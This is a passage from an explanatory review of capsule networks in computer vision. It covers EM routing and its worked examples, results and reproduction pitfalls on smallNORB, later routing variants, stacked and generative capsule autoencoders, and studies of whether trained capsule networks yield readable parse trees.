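2. M-step: multiply each share by the part's activation a_i, so that absent parts count for little. Then set each whole's mean to the weighted average of its votes, μ_j = Σ_i R_ij V_ij / Σ_i R_ij, and its variance to the weighted average squared distance from that mean, σ_j² = Σ_i R_ij (V_ij − μ_j)² / Σ_i R_ij, separately in each dimension.
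3. Compute the whole's activation: a_j = logistic(λ(β_a − Σ_h (β_u + ln σ_jh) Σ_i R_ij)), where h runs over the 16 dimensions and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).
4. E-step: compute p_ij, the probability density of part i's vote under the Gaussian of whole j, and set R_ij = a_j p_ij / Σ_k a_k p_ik. Go back to step 2.

Routing usually takes three passes. β_a and β_u are learned during training, while λ increases with each pass on a fixed schedule, which pushes the activations closer to 0 or 1. The shares in step 4 have the same form as in the credibility networks, except that a whole's suitability as a parent now depends on how well the pose fits.

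EM routing differs from textbook EM in two ways. In textbook EM, all the Gaussians compete for one set of points, but here each whole has its own matrices, so the same parts can form a tight cluster for one whole and a scattered one for another. A whole can also be off, and the activations in a layer need not sum to 1, unlike textbook EM's mixing proportions, which are the fractions of the data that belong to each Gaussian.

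### When a whole switches on

The activation rule comes from the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the explanation itself. Suppose routing has assigned some parts to a face. Without the face, describing each part's pose takes a fixed −β_u nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the face, it takes −β_a nats to state that the face is present and give its mean and variance. Each part's description then only has to record how far its vote lies from the mean, which in one dimension takes an average of ln σ + 1.42 nats per vote. The logistic function turns the reduction in description length into an activation. In step 3, β_u includes the constant 1.42.

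A made-up example shows what this does in one dimension, the horizontal position of the whole. Suppose describing a vote without a whole takes 3 nats, about as many as it takes to pick one pixel out of 20. Switching on a whole takes 4 nats, and λ is 1. Five parts vote for whole A at positions 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51, and for whole B at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. In the first pass, each part is split equally between the two wholes, so each whole gets 2.5 votes.

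| | σ | Cost without the whole | Cost with the whole | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pass 1 | 0.63 | 7.5 | 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 | 0.75 |
| B, pass 1 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 4 + 10.2 = 14.2 | 0.001 |
| A, pass 2 | 0.63 | 15.0 | 4 + 4.8 = 8.8 | 0.998 |
| B, pass 2 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 4 + 0.0 = 4.0 | 0.02 |

The tight cluster saves 1.1 nats in the first pass, and the loose one would add 6.7. The E-step then gives A more than 99.9% of every part, so in the second pass A's saving grows to 6.2 nats and B has almost nothing left to explain. This explaining away is much sharper than in the 2017 loop. The number of votes matters as well as their spread. If only two parts voted for A, at 49.5 and 50.5, they would save 0.55 nats after the fixed cost, giving an activation of 0.63.

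Hinton and colleagues show that the E-step, the M-step and the activation rule all reduce the same objective, the free energy. This is the expected description length minus the entropy of the assignments and activations.

### Votes instead of parts

The description-length argument is about generation, but the computation uses votes, as in recognition. To follow the argument exactly, the network would multiply the whole's pose by the inverse of W_ij to predict the part's pose, and measure the error in that prediction. Hinton and colleagues call their version "incorrect" and chose it because it needs less computation. The exact version would require inverting the matrices and then multiplying by the inverses on every pass.

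The shortcut has a flaw, because a matrix that shrinks votes also makes them appear to agree. If B's matrices shrank its votes tenfold, to 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, its σ would fall to 1.41. If B had all five parts, using it would then take 12.8 nats instead of 24.3, less than the 15 nats that the parts take without it. B would switch on with an activation of 0.90, although its parts fit together no better than before. In the extreme case, every matrix is zero and all votes coincide. The network avoids this because only training on labelled images can change the matrices, and a network in which every class switched on for every image would classify badly. The wholes in EM routing therefore explain votes, and only the labels ensure that this has anything to do with explaining parts. Routing also never revises the votes, a limitation that Hinton later tried to remove with GLOM.

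### The network and its loss

The new network routes three times, whereas the 2017 network routed only once, from parts to digits. An ordinary convolutional layer feeds 32 types of primary capsule, followed by two layers of convolutional capsules with 32 types each, and then one capsule per class. A convolutional capsule takes votes only from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the layer below, with the same matrices at every position.

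The last layer shares its matrices across positions too, so a wheel in the top left of the image and a wheel in the bottom right would otherwise cast identical votes for the position of a car. Coordinate addition fixes this by adding the scaled row and column of the centre of each capsule's image patch to two entries in the right-hand column of its vote, where a graphics matrix stores translation. The learned matrix then only has to supply the fine position within the patch. With this addition, what the network learns about a hook in one corner also applies two cells to the right, which was not true of the 2017 network.

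Training uses the spread loss, which depends on the gap between the activation a_t of the correct class and the activation a_i of each wrong one:

L = Σ_{i≠t} max(0, m − (a_t − a_i))²

The margin m starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.9 during training. If the correct class has an activation of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, the loss is zero at first, because the gap of 0.3 exceeds the margin. By the end, the same gap gives a loss of 0.36. Hinton and colleagues start with the small margin to avoid dead capsules in the earlier layers.

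### Results on smallNORB

Hinton and colleagues developed the system on smallNORB because only shape distinguishes its images. The dataset has ten toys in each of five classes (airplanes, cars, trucks, humans and animals), all painted matte green. Five toys of each class are for training and five for testing. Each toy appears from 18 azimuths (directions around the toy) and 9 elevations under 6 lighting conditions.

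The network, which has 310,000 weights, misclassified 1.8% of the test images. A baseline CNN with two convolutional layers and 4.2 million weights misclassified 5.2%. A smaller version of the capsule network, with 68,000 weights, had an error of 2.2%. The previous best published result was 2.56%, from a CNN trained with distorted images and extra filtered inputs. The 45% reduction in errors from that result, given in the abstract, depends on averaging the network's answers over several crops of each test image, which lowers its error to 1.4%. With one crop, the reduction is 30%.

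They also varied the components one at a time:

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Full model, three routing passes | 1.8% |
| One pass | 9.7% |
| Two passes | 2.2% |
| Five passes | 3.9% |
| Poses as vectors instead of matrices | 2.9% |
| No coordinate addition | 2.6% |
| Margin loss of 2017 | 3.2% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 5.8% |
| Activations as mixing proportions | 4.5% |

The drop from 9.7% to 1.8% is far stronger evidence for routing than the handful of MNIST images in the 2017 paper. But the loss function matters almost as much. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the capsule network did worse than the baseline CNN. Results outside smallNORB were less impressive. The error was 0.44% on MNIST, compared with 0.25% for the 2017 network, and 11.9% on CIFAR-10.

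### Unfamiliar viewpoints

To test the argument from viewpoint, Hinton and colleagues trained both networks on only six azimuths (300, 320, 340, 0, 20 and 40 degrees), then tested them on azimuths from 60 to 280 degrees. In a second experiment, they trained on the three lowest elevations and tested on the other six. As in the affNIST test of 2017, they stopped training the capsule network once its error on familiar angles matched the CNN's, which was 3.7% for azimuth and 4.3% for elevation.

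On the new azimuths, the capsule network had an error rate of 13.5% and the CNN 20%. On the new elevations, the rates were 12.3% and 17.8%. The capsule network made about 30% fewer errors in both cases, which supports the argument. But its error rate still more than tripled on new azimuths. This may be partly because its first layer is an ordinary convolutional one, which has to recognise the parts from new angles before any pose can help. A matrix also cannot predict the back of a truck from the front, and the training images never showed the back.

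Others have since repeated the test with the same matching. *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Leontidis and Kollias, 2019) and *Quaternion Capsule Networks* (2020) both include their own reruns of EM routing alongside a new design. The design in *Quaternion Capsule Networks* represents poses with quaternions, which use four numbers to describe a rotation in three dimensions. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) replaces the EM loop with a procedure that does not iterate.

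| Network | Error, new azimuths | Error, new elevations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline CNN | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| EM routing, original | 13.5% | 12.3% |
| EM routing, rerun by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| EM routing, rerun in *Quaternion Capsule Networks* | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Variational Bayes routing | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| Non-iterative cluster routing | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Quaternion capsules | 7.5% | 11.5% |

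The azimuth result for EM routing holds up well. The elevation result is less certain, since the advantage over the CNN was only 2 points in one rerun. The CNN figures come from one small network from 2018, so the table shows that capsules beat that network but is weak evidence about CNNs in general. The advantage also does not seem to depend on the EM loop, because cluster routing does about as well without iterating.

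### Getting it to work

Hinton and colleagues did not release their code, and others struggled to reproduce the results. In 2019, the best accuracies of three public implementations on smallNORB were between 89.5% and 91.8%, compared with 97.8% for the original paper's small network. Gritzman (2019), in *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" by Hinton*, traced the trouble to three pitfalls.

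One problem concerns wholes with a single part. A lone vote equals its own mean, so the variance is zero and ln σ is minus infinity. The description cost, which can be negative because it uses probability densities, then falls without limit, and the whole switches on. It shouldn't, since agreement takes at least two votes. Statisticians call this variance collapse. In Gritzman's experiments it never occurred with one or two routing passes but consistently did with three or more, because by then the shares approach 0 and 1. As a remedy, Gritzman added 0.0001 to every variance. That keeps the numbers finite, but in the example with pixels a lone vote would still give the whole an activation of 0.90.

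The amount of data each capsule receives can also cause problems. In the small network, 400 capsules feed 5 class capsules, so each class capsule receives 80 parts on average, compared with about 2 or 3 for a capsule in the earlier layers. The activation rule multiplies by this amount, so at the start of training it can push the activations of the class capsules to 0 or 1, or leave those of the earlier capsules stuck near their initial value. To correct for this, Gritzman divides the amount by the average for the layer.

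The last pitfall is restricting competition to a single position. A nose may lie within reach of face capsules at several neighbouring positions, and all of them should compete for it. In several public versions, only the different types of whole at the same position competed. The nose could then be fully assigned to each of two faces one cell apart, which breaks the rule that a part has one parent.

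With all three corrections, Gritzman's version reached 95.4%, still short of the original. It did best with two passes and fell to 93.7% with three, the number that worked best for Hinton and colleagues. Gritzman did not measure the effect of each correction separately.

### Putting priors on the clusters

De Sousa Ribeiro, Leontidis and Kollias addressed the cause of variance collapse by replacing EM with variational Bayes. EM finds a single best value for each mean and variance, and for a lone vote the best variance is zero. Variational Bayes instead keeps a probability distribution over these values. It starts from a prior, which describes what is plausible before any votes arrive, and updates it with the votes.

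The prior acts like a few imaginary votes. With the default settings, it changes the mean of a whole as if there were one extra vote at zero. It also adds a constant to the measured scatter, so the estimated variance cannot reach zero. This constant resembles Gritzman's 0.0001, except that the prior has less influence as the number of real votes grows. Another prior, on the mixing proportions, controls how many wholes tend to share the parts.

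De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also use the mixing proportions instead of the wholes' activations during the passes. The network computes the activations only once, at the end, from the mixing proportion and the concentration of the votes. They report that this stabilised training, and it is the main reason their routing runs almost 20% faster than EM.

The cleanest comparison replaces their routing with their own implementation of EM in an otherwise identical network. Compared with EM, their routing lowered the error from 1.97% to 1.6% on smallNORB, from 6.14% to 5.2% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), from 5.17% to 3.9% on photographs of house numbers, and from 12.26% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10. These gains are consistent but modest, and EM ran with settings chosen for their routing. On affNIST, their network got 96.9% right after they matched its MNIST accuracy to that of earlier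 capsule networks, compared with 79% for the 2017 network. But it differs from the 2017 network in much more than routing, including its three ordinary convolutional layers before the first capsules.

A cruder remedy, used in *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), is to drop the variances and measure only the distance between each vote and the centre of its cluster. This cut running time by nearly 40% compared with EM routing in the same network, and the error on smallNORB was 2.2%. If the networks remain accurate without so much of the Gaussian model, their accuracy probably doesn't depend on the exact form of the description-length argument. *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) reports the lowest error on smallNORB among these variants, 0.9%, but its network used the full images, which have nine times as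 many pixels as the crops in the original experiment.

### Routing as inverted attention

Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*, gave up the Gaussians and the activations as well. Their loop has three steps:

1. Measure the agreement between a part and a whole as the scalar product of the part's vote and the whole's current pose.
2. Convert each part's agreements into shares with a softmax over the wholes.
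3. Set the pose of each whole to the weighted sum of its votes, then apply layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in the pose so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The scalar product and the softmax come from attention in transformers, but with the competition reversed, as in the earlier capsule networks. All the wholes start at zero, so the first pass splits each part equally among them. Unlike the 2017 loop, this one does not add up agreements from pass to pass. After the first pass, all layers update at the same time, whereas earlier networks finished routing one layer before starting the next.

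Without an activation, the network can represent a whole's absence only through a special value of its pose. No step evaluates whether the whole is worth including. Tsai and colleagues say they removed the requirement that wholes explain their parts, and they credit this for the improved accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, with one convolutional layer before the capsules, the new routing method classified 85.2% of images correctly, compared with 84.1% for the 2017 routing, 82.2% for EM routing and 87.1% for a plain CNN. Replacing that layer with a stack of residual blocks, the components of a much deeper type of CNN called ResNet, raised accuracy to 95.14% for the new method and 92.15% for EM routing. The standard ResNet-18 reached 95.11%, with 11.2 million weights to the new capsule network's 1.8 million. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the new method reached 78.0% and ResNet-18 77.9%, but EM routing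 reached only 58.1%.

Most of the improvement over the simpler capsule network came from the residual blocks, which are ordinary convolutional layers. No network with the same blocks but no capsules was tested, so it is unclear how much the capsules contributed. The experiments do show which changes to the routing mattered. Removing layer normalisation sharply reduced accuracy, and with five passes it made the network give every class the same probability. Restoring the activations of EM routing also made the network perform worse. With the new method, accuracy rose with the number of passes, while EM routing worked best with two passes and much worse with any other number.

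Tsai and colleagues also tested the method on images of one digit or two overlapping digits, counting an answer as correct only if it named every digit. The capsule network got 85.7% right, and a CNN with average pooling got 79.8%. They noted that the comparison was unfair because routing has weights and average pooling has none. When they replaced the CNN's pooling with a fully connected layer, so that both networks had about 42.5 million weights, the CNN reached 84.8%.

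## Generative capsules: wholes that predict the poses of their parts

The wholes in EM routing explained their parts' votes rather than the parts themselves. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) reversed the computation so that each object predicts the poses of its parts. Training raises the probability of the poses that the network found in the image, and it needs no labels because the prediction errors provide the training signal.

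The network has two stages. The part stage breaks the image into parts and redraws the image from them. The object stage groups the parts into objects and predicts the parts' poses from the objects.

### From pixels to parts

The part stage has a fixed number of part capsules, 24 for MNIST. For each one, a convolutional encoder computes a pose of six numbers, a probability d_m that the part is present, and 16 "special features" that can encode anything else about the part. Each capsule also has an 11 × 11 pixel template, which is learned during training and is the same for every image. To reconstruct the image, the decoder shifts, rotates, scales and shears each template according to its pose, then overlays the results, weighted by d_m and by a learned transparency mask.

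The model treats each pixel as a mixture of the templates that cover it plus Gaussian noise, and training maximises the probability of the image. On MNIST, the model learns templates that look like strokes. The transforming autoencoder of 2011 had to be given the image's shift to learn coordinates, whereas here the six numbers behave like a pose because the decoder uses them only to place a template.

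### From parts to objects

The object stage begins with a set transformer, a network of attention layers whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. It takes in all the parts with their poses, templates and special features, and computes a presence probability a_k, a pose matrix OV_k and a feature vector for every object capsule k. From the feature vector, a small network computes three things for each part m: the part's pose relative to the object, OP_km, the probability a_km that the object has this part, and a tolerance λ_km. The predicted pose of the part is

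V_km = OV_k OP_km

OP_km is the sum of a fixed matrix and a correction that depends on the image. A penalty keeps the corrections small, so an object can deform a little but cannot turn into a different object.

The set transformer uses all the parts together to propose objects in a single pass, so the parts no longer vote and there is no routing loop. It can infer the angle of a face from the positions of two round eyes. In the earlier networks, each part had to predict the pose of the whole on its own, and a single round eye doesn't provide enough information to do that.

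### One part and two objects

The object stage maximises the likelihood of the parts' poses x_m:

p(x, d) = Π_m [ Σ_k w_km N(x_m | V_km, λ_km) ]^(d_m), with w_km = a_k a_km / Σ_i a_i Σ_j a_ij

N(x | V, λ) is the density at x of a Gaussian centred on V with standard deviation λ. The likelihood is a product over parts, so one part that no object predicts makes it tiny. An absent part has d_m = 0, so its factor is 1.

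In a made-up example, two objects share a part, a stroke at horizontal position 50. Object A is present with probability 0.9 and predicts position 51 with a tolerance of 2. Object B is present with probability 0.6 and predicts position 56 with a tolerance of 4. If each object predicts the same four parts with probability 1, the denominator is 4 · (0.9 + 0.6) = 6.

| | Weight | Density at 50 | Product |
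|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.0264 |
| Object B | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.0032 |

The stroke's likelihood is the sum, about 0.030, and A contributes 89% of it, so the network assigns the stroke to A. Switching B off would raise A's weight to 0.25 and the likelihood to 0.044. If A were off, however, the likelihood would be zero without B. This is another example of explaining away, but it involves no routing.

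The two weights add up to 0.25 instead of 1 because the denominator also counts the other three parts. Only this denominator penalises an object for predicting a missing part, since the prediction uses up weight that other parts could have had. The network can avoid even this penalty by lowering a_km, so a face is penalised very little when a scarf hides its mouth.

Training on the likelihood alone didn't produce useful objects, because the network either used every capsule for every image or always used the same few. Kosiorek and colleagues added a loss that spreads activity evenly over the object capsules and pushes the number active per image towards the number of capsules divided by the number of classes, which is 2.4 for MNIST. The loss assumes that each image shows one object and that all classes are equally common. They also stopped the object stage from adjusting the poses it has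 to predict, partly to keep training from collapsing. As a result, an object can't correct a part during recognition, whereas GLOM's top-down network is meant to allow this.

### What the autoencoder learned

The simplest test used points instead of pixels. Each scene had up to 11 points, the corners of at most two squares and a triangle, all randomly shifted, rotated and scaled. The object stage had to group the points that belonged together without being told the shapes. It consistently assigned fewer than 4% of the points wrongly. A network with the same encoder, but a decoder that predicted the points directly instead of through a pose, got 26% wrong at best. The object stage's error rose to around 10% without an extra loss that required each active object to explain at least two points.

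For images, Kosiorek and colleagues trained the network without labels, sorted the images into ten clusters according to which object capsules were active, and matched each cluster to a class. They also used labels to train a linear classifier on the same capsule activities.

| Accuracy | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering the raw images | 53.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
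| Best earlier unsupervised method | 98.7% | 57.3% | 57.6% |
| Stacked capsules, clustered | 98.7% | 55.3% | 25.0% |
| Stacked capsules, linear classifier | 99.0% | 67.3% | 33.5% |

The earlier methods trained on distorted copies of the images, and the one that did best on SVHN started from features learned on another, labelled dataset. The capsule network needed neither, which makes its results on digits impressive, but on CIFAR-10 it barely improved on clustering the pixels. Kosiorek and colleagues suspect that fixed templates cannot represent real objects, and suggest adding a separate component to account for backgrounds.

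Two details weaken the MNIST figure. It matches the result for digits shifted around a larger 40 × 40 canvas, while on ordinary MNIST the average was 95.3% and varied by almost 5 points between runs. The researchers also used labels to choose the training settings, based on the linear classifier's accuracy on a validation set.

Removing components one at a time, on the larger canvas, gave these results:

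| Version | Accuracy | Accuracy on affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98.7% | 92.2% |
| No sparsity losses | 82.0% | 59.0% |
| No deformation of objects | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| No special features | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Simple network in place of the set transformer | 36.3% | 25.3% |

The set transformer matters most. The loss of 40 points without special features is more troubling for the theory, because those features carry information from the image to the objects without passing through the geometry. But the result without them varied by over 30 points between runs, so training may have failed in some cases.

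### Writing the model down first

Smith, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Capsule Networks*, objected that the likelihoods in this design do not add up to a model. Each describes one stage, nothing gives the probability that a part is present, and a barrier separates the training of the two stages. They started instead from a complete recipe for generating an image:

1. Switch each object on or off at random, and draw a pose for it.
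2. Let each part choose one parent among the objects that are on, with the same kind of shares as in the credibility networks. A dummy parent is always available for clutter.
3. Switch the part on with a probability that depends on its parent.
4. Set the part's pose to the parent's pose times a learned matrix, plus some noise.
5. Draw the templates of the parts over one another and add noise to the pixels.

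Every step has a probability, so any complete interpretation of an image has one too, and a missing mouth now lowers it by a definite amount. Computing the probability of the image itself would require adding up the probabilities of all possible interpretations. Smith and colleagues therefore train the whole network to maximise a single quantity, a lower bound on the image's probability known as a variational bound.

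Raising the bound can also correct the encoder's first guess. The encoder, trained on upright digits, misread a 2 that had been rotated far from upright. When Smith and colleagues kept adjusting the poses and presences for that image to raise the bound, the redrawn digit improved markedly. The generative model could therefore explain the rotated 2, but the encoder had failed to find the explanation. The search is slow, since a thousand steps take about a thousand times as long as one pass of the encoder, and it improved classification by only half a point.

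They also trained linear classifiers on what the model inferred about each digit, and compared the model with a variational autoencoder, a common generative network without explicit poses. They trained all the networks on upright digits.

| Linear classifier's input | Upright | Turned 45° | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | affNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presences and poses | 97% | 90% | 77% | 65% | 92% |
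| Object presences only | 96% | 78% | 56% | 44% | 88% |
| Variational autoencoder | 94% | 69% | 44% | 34% | 40% |

The capsules perform much better at unfamiliar angles. But the values in the second row fall by more than half, whereas they would stay level if the presence of an object were invariant.

Then they added rotated digits to the training set, which should have made the task easier. The more rotation they added, the less the object capsules specialised in particular digits. The stacked capsule autoencoder degraded similarly, and neither it nor the new model's presences reliably beat the variational autoencoder.

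Smith and colleagues attribute the failure to the learned parts. Many of the templates are nearly rotated or stretched copies of each other, so the encoder can draw the same stroke equally well with one template when the digit is upright and another when it is on its side. But an object predicts the pose of a particular template, so the prediction fails when the encoder switches to another. The invariant relation between part and whole is useful only if the network identifies the same parts from every angle.

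### Matching points to templates

Nazabal, Tsagkas and Williams (2022), in *Inference and Learning for Generative Capsule Models*, confirmed this instability in the original part stage, where one template covered different strokes of a 4 as the digit rotated. They set aside the problem of finding parts and asked how well a network could match given parts to objects. They argued that capsule research had described the problem backwards, and that researchers should first specify how an object produces its parts, then derive the routing procedure from that.

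Their objects are templates with known points. If a template has a point at (p_x, p_y), an object at (t_x, t_y) with scale s and rotation θ puts that point at

x = t_x + p_x · s cos θ + p_y · s sin θ
y = t_y + p_y · s cos θ − p_x · s sin θ

The equations are linear in the four unknowns t_x, t_y, s cos θ and s sin θ, so once the matches are known, finding the object's pose is little harder than fitting a line to data.

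The hard part is the matching. Each observed point should match one template point, and each template point at most one observed point. The number of possible matchings grows factorially, so Nazabal and colleagues work with a table of match probabilities whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Their procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Update each object's pose, using every point in proportion to its match probabilities.
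2. Score each pairing by how close the point is to its predicted position, then rescale the rows and columns in turn until they all sum to 1.

The earlier routing procedures rescaled the scores in only one direction, so two noses could both support the same face. Suppose that point 1 fits corner a with a score of 0.9 and corner b with 0.8, while point 2 fits a with 0.9 and b with 0.1. Rescaling the rows alone makes a the more probable match for both points. Rescaling both rows and columns gives point 1 a probability of 0.74 of matching b, because point 2 fits b poorly and is therefore matched mostly to a.

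They doubted that the autoencoder's single pass could do this kind of reasoning when objects overlap, and compared the methods on the squares and triangles. They also included RANSAC, a method from 1981 that has no routing. It takes two points, assumes they are two particular corners of a template, solves for the pose, and checks whether the remaining corners are where that pose would put them, then tries the next pair. The table gives the share of scenes that each method reconstructed completely, with exact shapes and with noisy ones.

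| Method | Exact shapes | Some noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule autoencoder | 37% | 14% | 3% |
| Generative model, rows only | 18% | 17% | 13% |
| Generative model, rows and columns | 66% | 60% | 38% |
| RANSAC | 100% | 96% | 84% |

The two middle rows are the most informative comparison, because only the matching rule differs. Without the two-way constraint, the explicit model is no better than the autoencoder at interpreting exact shapes. The comparison with the autoencoder is less even, because it had to learn the templates from 300,000 batches of 128 mixed scenes, while the other methods were given the true ones. Nazabal and colleagues showed that their model can learn an accurate template from 64 noisy examples, but each example showed only one shape. In their test, the autoencoder assigned only 83% of the points correctly, compared with over 96% in the original paper.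 Their score accounts for missing objects, which may explain some of the gap.

RANSAC performs better because two points fix the pose of a whole square, and a scene with at most 11 points has few pairs to try. It does less well when a single part gives little information about the whole. Nazabal and colleagues built synthetic faces from interchangeable eyes, noses, mouths, jaws and hair, and put two to five of them in a scene. RANSAC always assigned the parts correctly, and the variational method did so in 100% of scenes with two or three faces and 93.7% of scenes with five. But RANSAC inferred each face's appearance from one part, so its reconstructions had a higher error, 0.052 against 0.036 for the variational method. Using all the parts in a final step removed the difference.

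The face experiment does not test recognition from pixels, because both methods received every part already detected and labelled by type. It also does not allow a fair comparison with the autoencoder, whose simple templates could not represent such parts. The explicit model lets a designer supply known shapes, have objects learned separately and combined later, or replace the inference method.

### Parts from motion and from 3D shapes

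Both lines of criticism concern the parts, and reconstructing an image is a poor way to find them when most of its pixels are background. Sabour, Tagliasacchi and colleagues (2020) instead used motion in *Unsupervised Part Representation by Flow Capsules*, on the principle that things that move together usually belong together.

The encoder takes one image and gives each part capsule a shape, a pose and a depth. A decoder turns each shape into a mask, and the depths determine which mask is in front where several overlap. During training, the encoder processes two consecutive video frames. The change in a capsule's pose between frames determines how its pixels should move. The model moves the first frame's pixels accordingly, and the loss is the difference between the result and the second frame. The network doesn't have to generate texture or background because it can copy them from the first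 frame. After training, the encoder can infer the parts from a single still image.

They measured the overlap between the masks and the true shapes, where 1 is perfect. The overlap was 0.95 for circles, squares and triangles on plain backgrounds, and 0.89 for textured shapes on photographs. An earlier method that received the true motion during training scored 0.88 on the plain version. In a separate test of complete shapes, removing the ordering by depth lowered the capsules' score from 0.96 to 0.54. In videos of people exercising, the masks tended to divide the body at the joints. The overlap on 30 test images was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for the earlier method.

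Using these parts as input to the object stage of the stacked autoencoder raised clustering accuracy on the plain shapes from 48% to 79%. On the photographic backgrounds, accuracy rose from 49% to 52% with four clusters and from 51% to 74% with a hundred. Better parts therefore help, but cluttered backgrounds remained difficult. The method also does not yet account for a moving camera.

In *Canonical Capsules*, Sun, Tagliasacchi and colleagues (2020) looked for parts in three-dimensional objects given as clouds of points. They rotated and shifted each object in two random ways, and the network divided each copy into ten parts. Training directly enforced equivariance, by requiring the parts' positions to differ by exactly the known movement between the copies, and invariance, by requiring the parts' descriptions to stay the same. Another network used the descriptions to choose a standard orientation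 for each object, and a decoder rebuilt the object in that orientation.

On 13 classes of randomly oriented objects, a linear classifier on the resulting features was 87.3% accurate, compared with 78.6% for the best alternative and 71.1% for an earlier capsule network. Clustering without labels was 43.0% accurate, compared with 20.0% and 14.6%. When Sun and colleagues removed the equivariance loss for airplanes, the orientations the network assigned to the same airplane spread by 110 degrees instead of 8. These results make the network the clearest case of stable parts among these models, but its task was easier because training supplied the exact movement, each cloud contained one complete object, and a part's pose is only a position. The network also has just one level of parts.

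*HP-Capsule* (2022) adds a second level to model photographs of faces. It first learns capsules for subparts, which are patterns that recur in unlabelled images, then uses a transformer to assemble them into parts of the face. The regions that the part capsules cover also segment the face, so they can be scored against regions marked by people.

More recent work still tries to discover parts, though not always with capsules. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) includes a chapter on Flow Capsules and describes finding parts in cluttered images as a challenge for networks that learn by reconstruction. In *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025) hide patches of an image and fill the gaps with learned descriptions of parts, chosen by how closely they resemble the surrounding features.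 Restoring the hidden patches pushes these descriptions toward the shapes of real parts. The method does not use a whole to predict where its parts should be.

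## Whether trained capsule networks contain readable parse trees

Capsules were appealing partly because people could inspect a trained network and read its interpretation of an image. As Sabour and colleagues described it, the active capsules are the nodes of a parse tree and show which entities are present, the directions of their vectors give the entities' poses, and the coupling coefficients link parts to wholes.

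Anyone with a trained network can check this description. If it is right, different images should activate different capsules. Rotating an object should change the direction of its capsule's vector but not its length. A part should send most of its output to one whole, and to a different whole when the image requires it. For the parse tree to be readable, the capsules must also stand for things people recognise. Nothing in the 2017 training ensures this below the digit layer.

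### What the numbers in a capsule control

The earliest evidence came from the decoder, which draws a digit from the 16 numbers in that digit's capsule. Sabour and colleagues changed one number at a time in steps of 0.05, up to 0.25 in either direction, and decoded the results. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled stroke thickness or a local feature, such as the length of a 6's ascender or the size of its loop. Some changed two things at once, such as scale and thickness.

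The researchers based these descriptions on looking at the drawings, which they did not compare with measured widths or slants. The test also covers only the top layer, where the labels had already fixed what each capsule stands for. Networks without capsules can also learn readable numbers. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) mentions InfoGAN, a generative network that learns separate controls for the rotation and width of MNIST digits.

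Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023), in *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, also looked at the lower layers. They varied each number over the whole range of activations the network produced on the dataset, instead of a fixed 0.25. They also identified the most relevant units in each layer, measured how much performance dropped without them, and made heatmaps of the image regions these units responded to. They tested several capsule networks on MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and photographs of celebrity faces. They concluded that the representations may be neither as disentangled (one property per number) nor as closely tied to parts and wholes as the literature commonly claims.

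### Following the links

Routing leaves a record of which parts supported which whole. Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018), in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, call this a "relevance path by agreement". For an ordinary network, researchers have to construct such a path afterwards, for example by passing the output score back through the layers and dividing it among the neurons. The paper gives the example of a scrambled face, as in the Picasso problem. The capsules for the face's five components all have high probabilities, but the face capsule has a low one because their votes disagree.

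Such an explanation would be very good to get from a network, but the scrambled face is a diagram, not an experimental result. The experiments used MNIST and gave each digit capsule only two numbers. Varying them changed the digit's thickness and shape together. Among the misclassified digits in a set of 1,000, the correct class had the second-longest vector in every case but one, where it came third. This is useful, but any classifier that ranks its answers also gives a second choice. Shahroudnejad and colleagues had no labelled parts to compare a path with, and they did not test the explanations on people. They also argued that squashing drives the coupling coefficients of irrelevant parts towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal coefficients that Renzulli and colleagues found in trained networks.

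Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting capsule networks for image classification by routing path visualization*, traced the links in trained networks. Their method calculates how much of each region of an image reaches each capsule through the routing, and a person uses the resulting map to infer what the capsule detects. They tested it on several real-world datasets and report that the maps can precisely locate the predicted class, although the networks were trained only on images and class labels.

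One can check a map against an object's location, which is independent of the network. The experiments on digit capsules had no such external check. But location concerns the whole object, and a network could route the right region to the right class without dividing the object into parts. Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from the gradients of ordinary CNNs, also shows where the evidence for a class lies. Bhullar and colleagues write that the maps allow people to "speculate" about how the network reaches its prediction.

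### Capsules with assigned meanings

LaLonde and colleagues decided in advance what each capsule would mean. Their network, X-Caps, assesses lung nodules in CT scans from a dataset of over 1,000 patients. Radiologists had scored each nodule from 1 to 5 on six visual attributes, including how round it is and how sharp its margin is. The network has one capsule per attribute, and training pushes the length of each capsule's vector towards the radiologists' average score for that attribute. A final layer then uses the six capsules to predict how likely the nodule is to be malignant.

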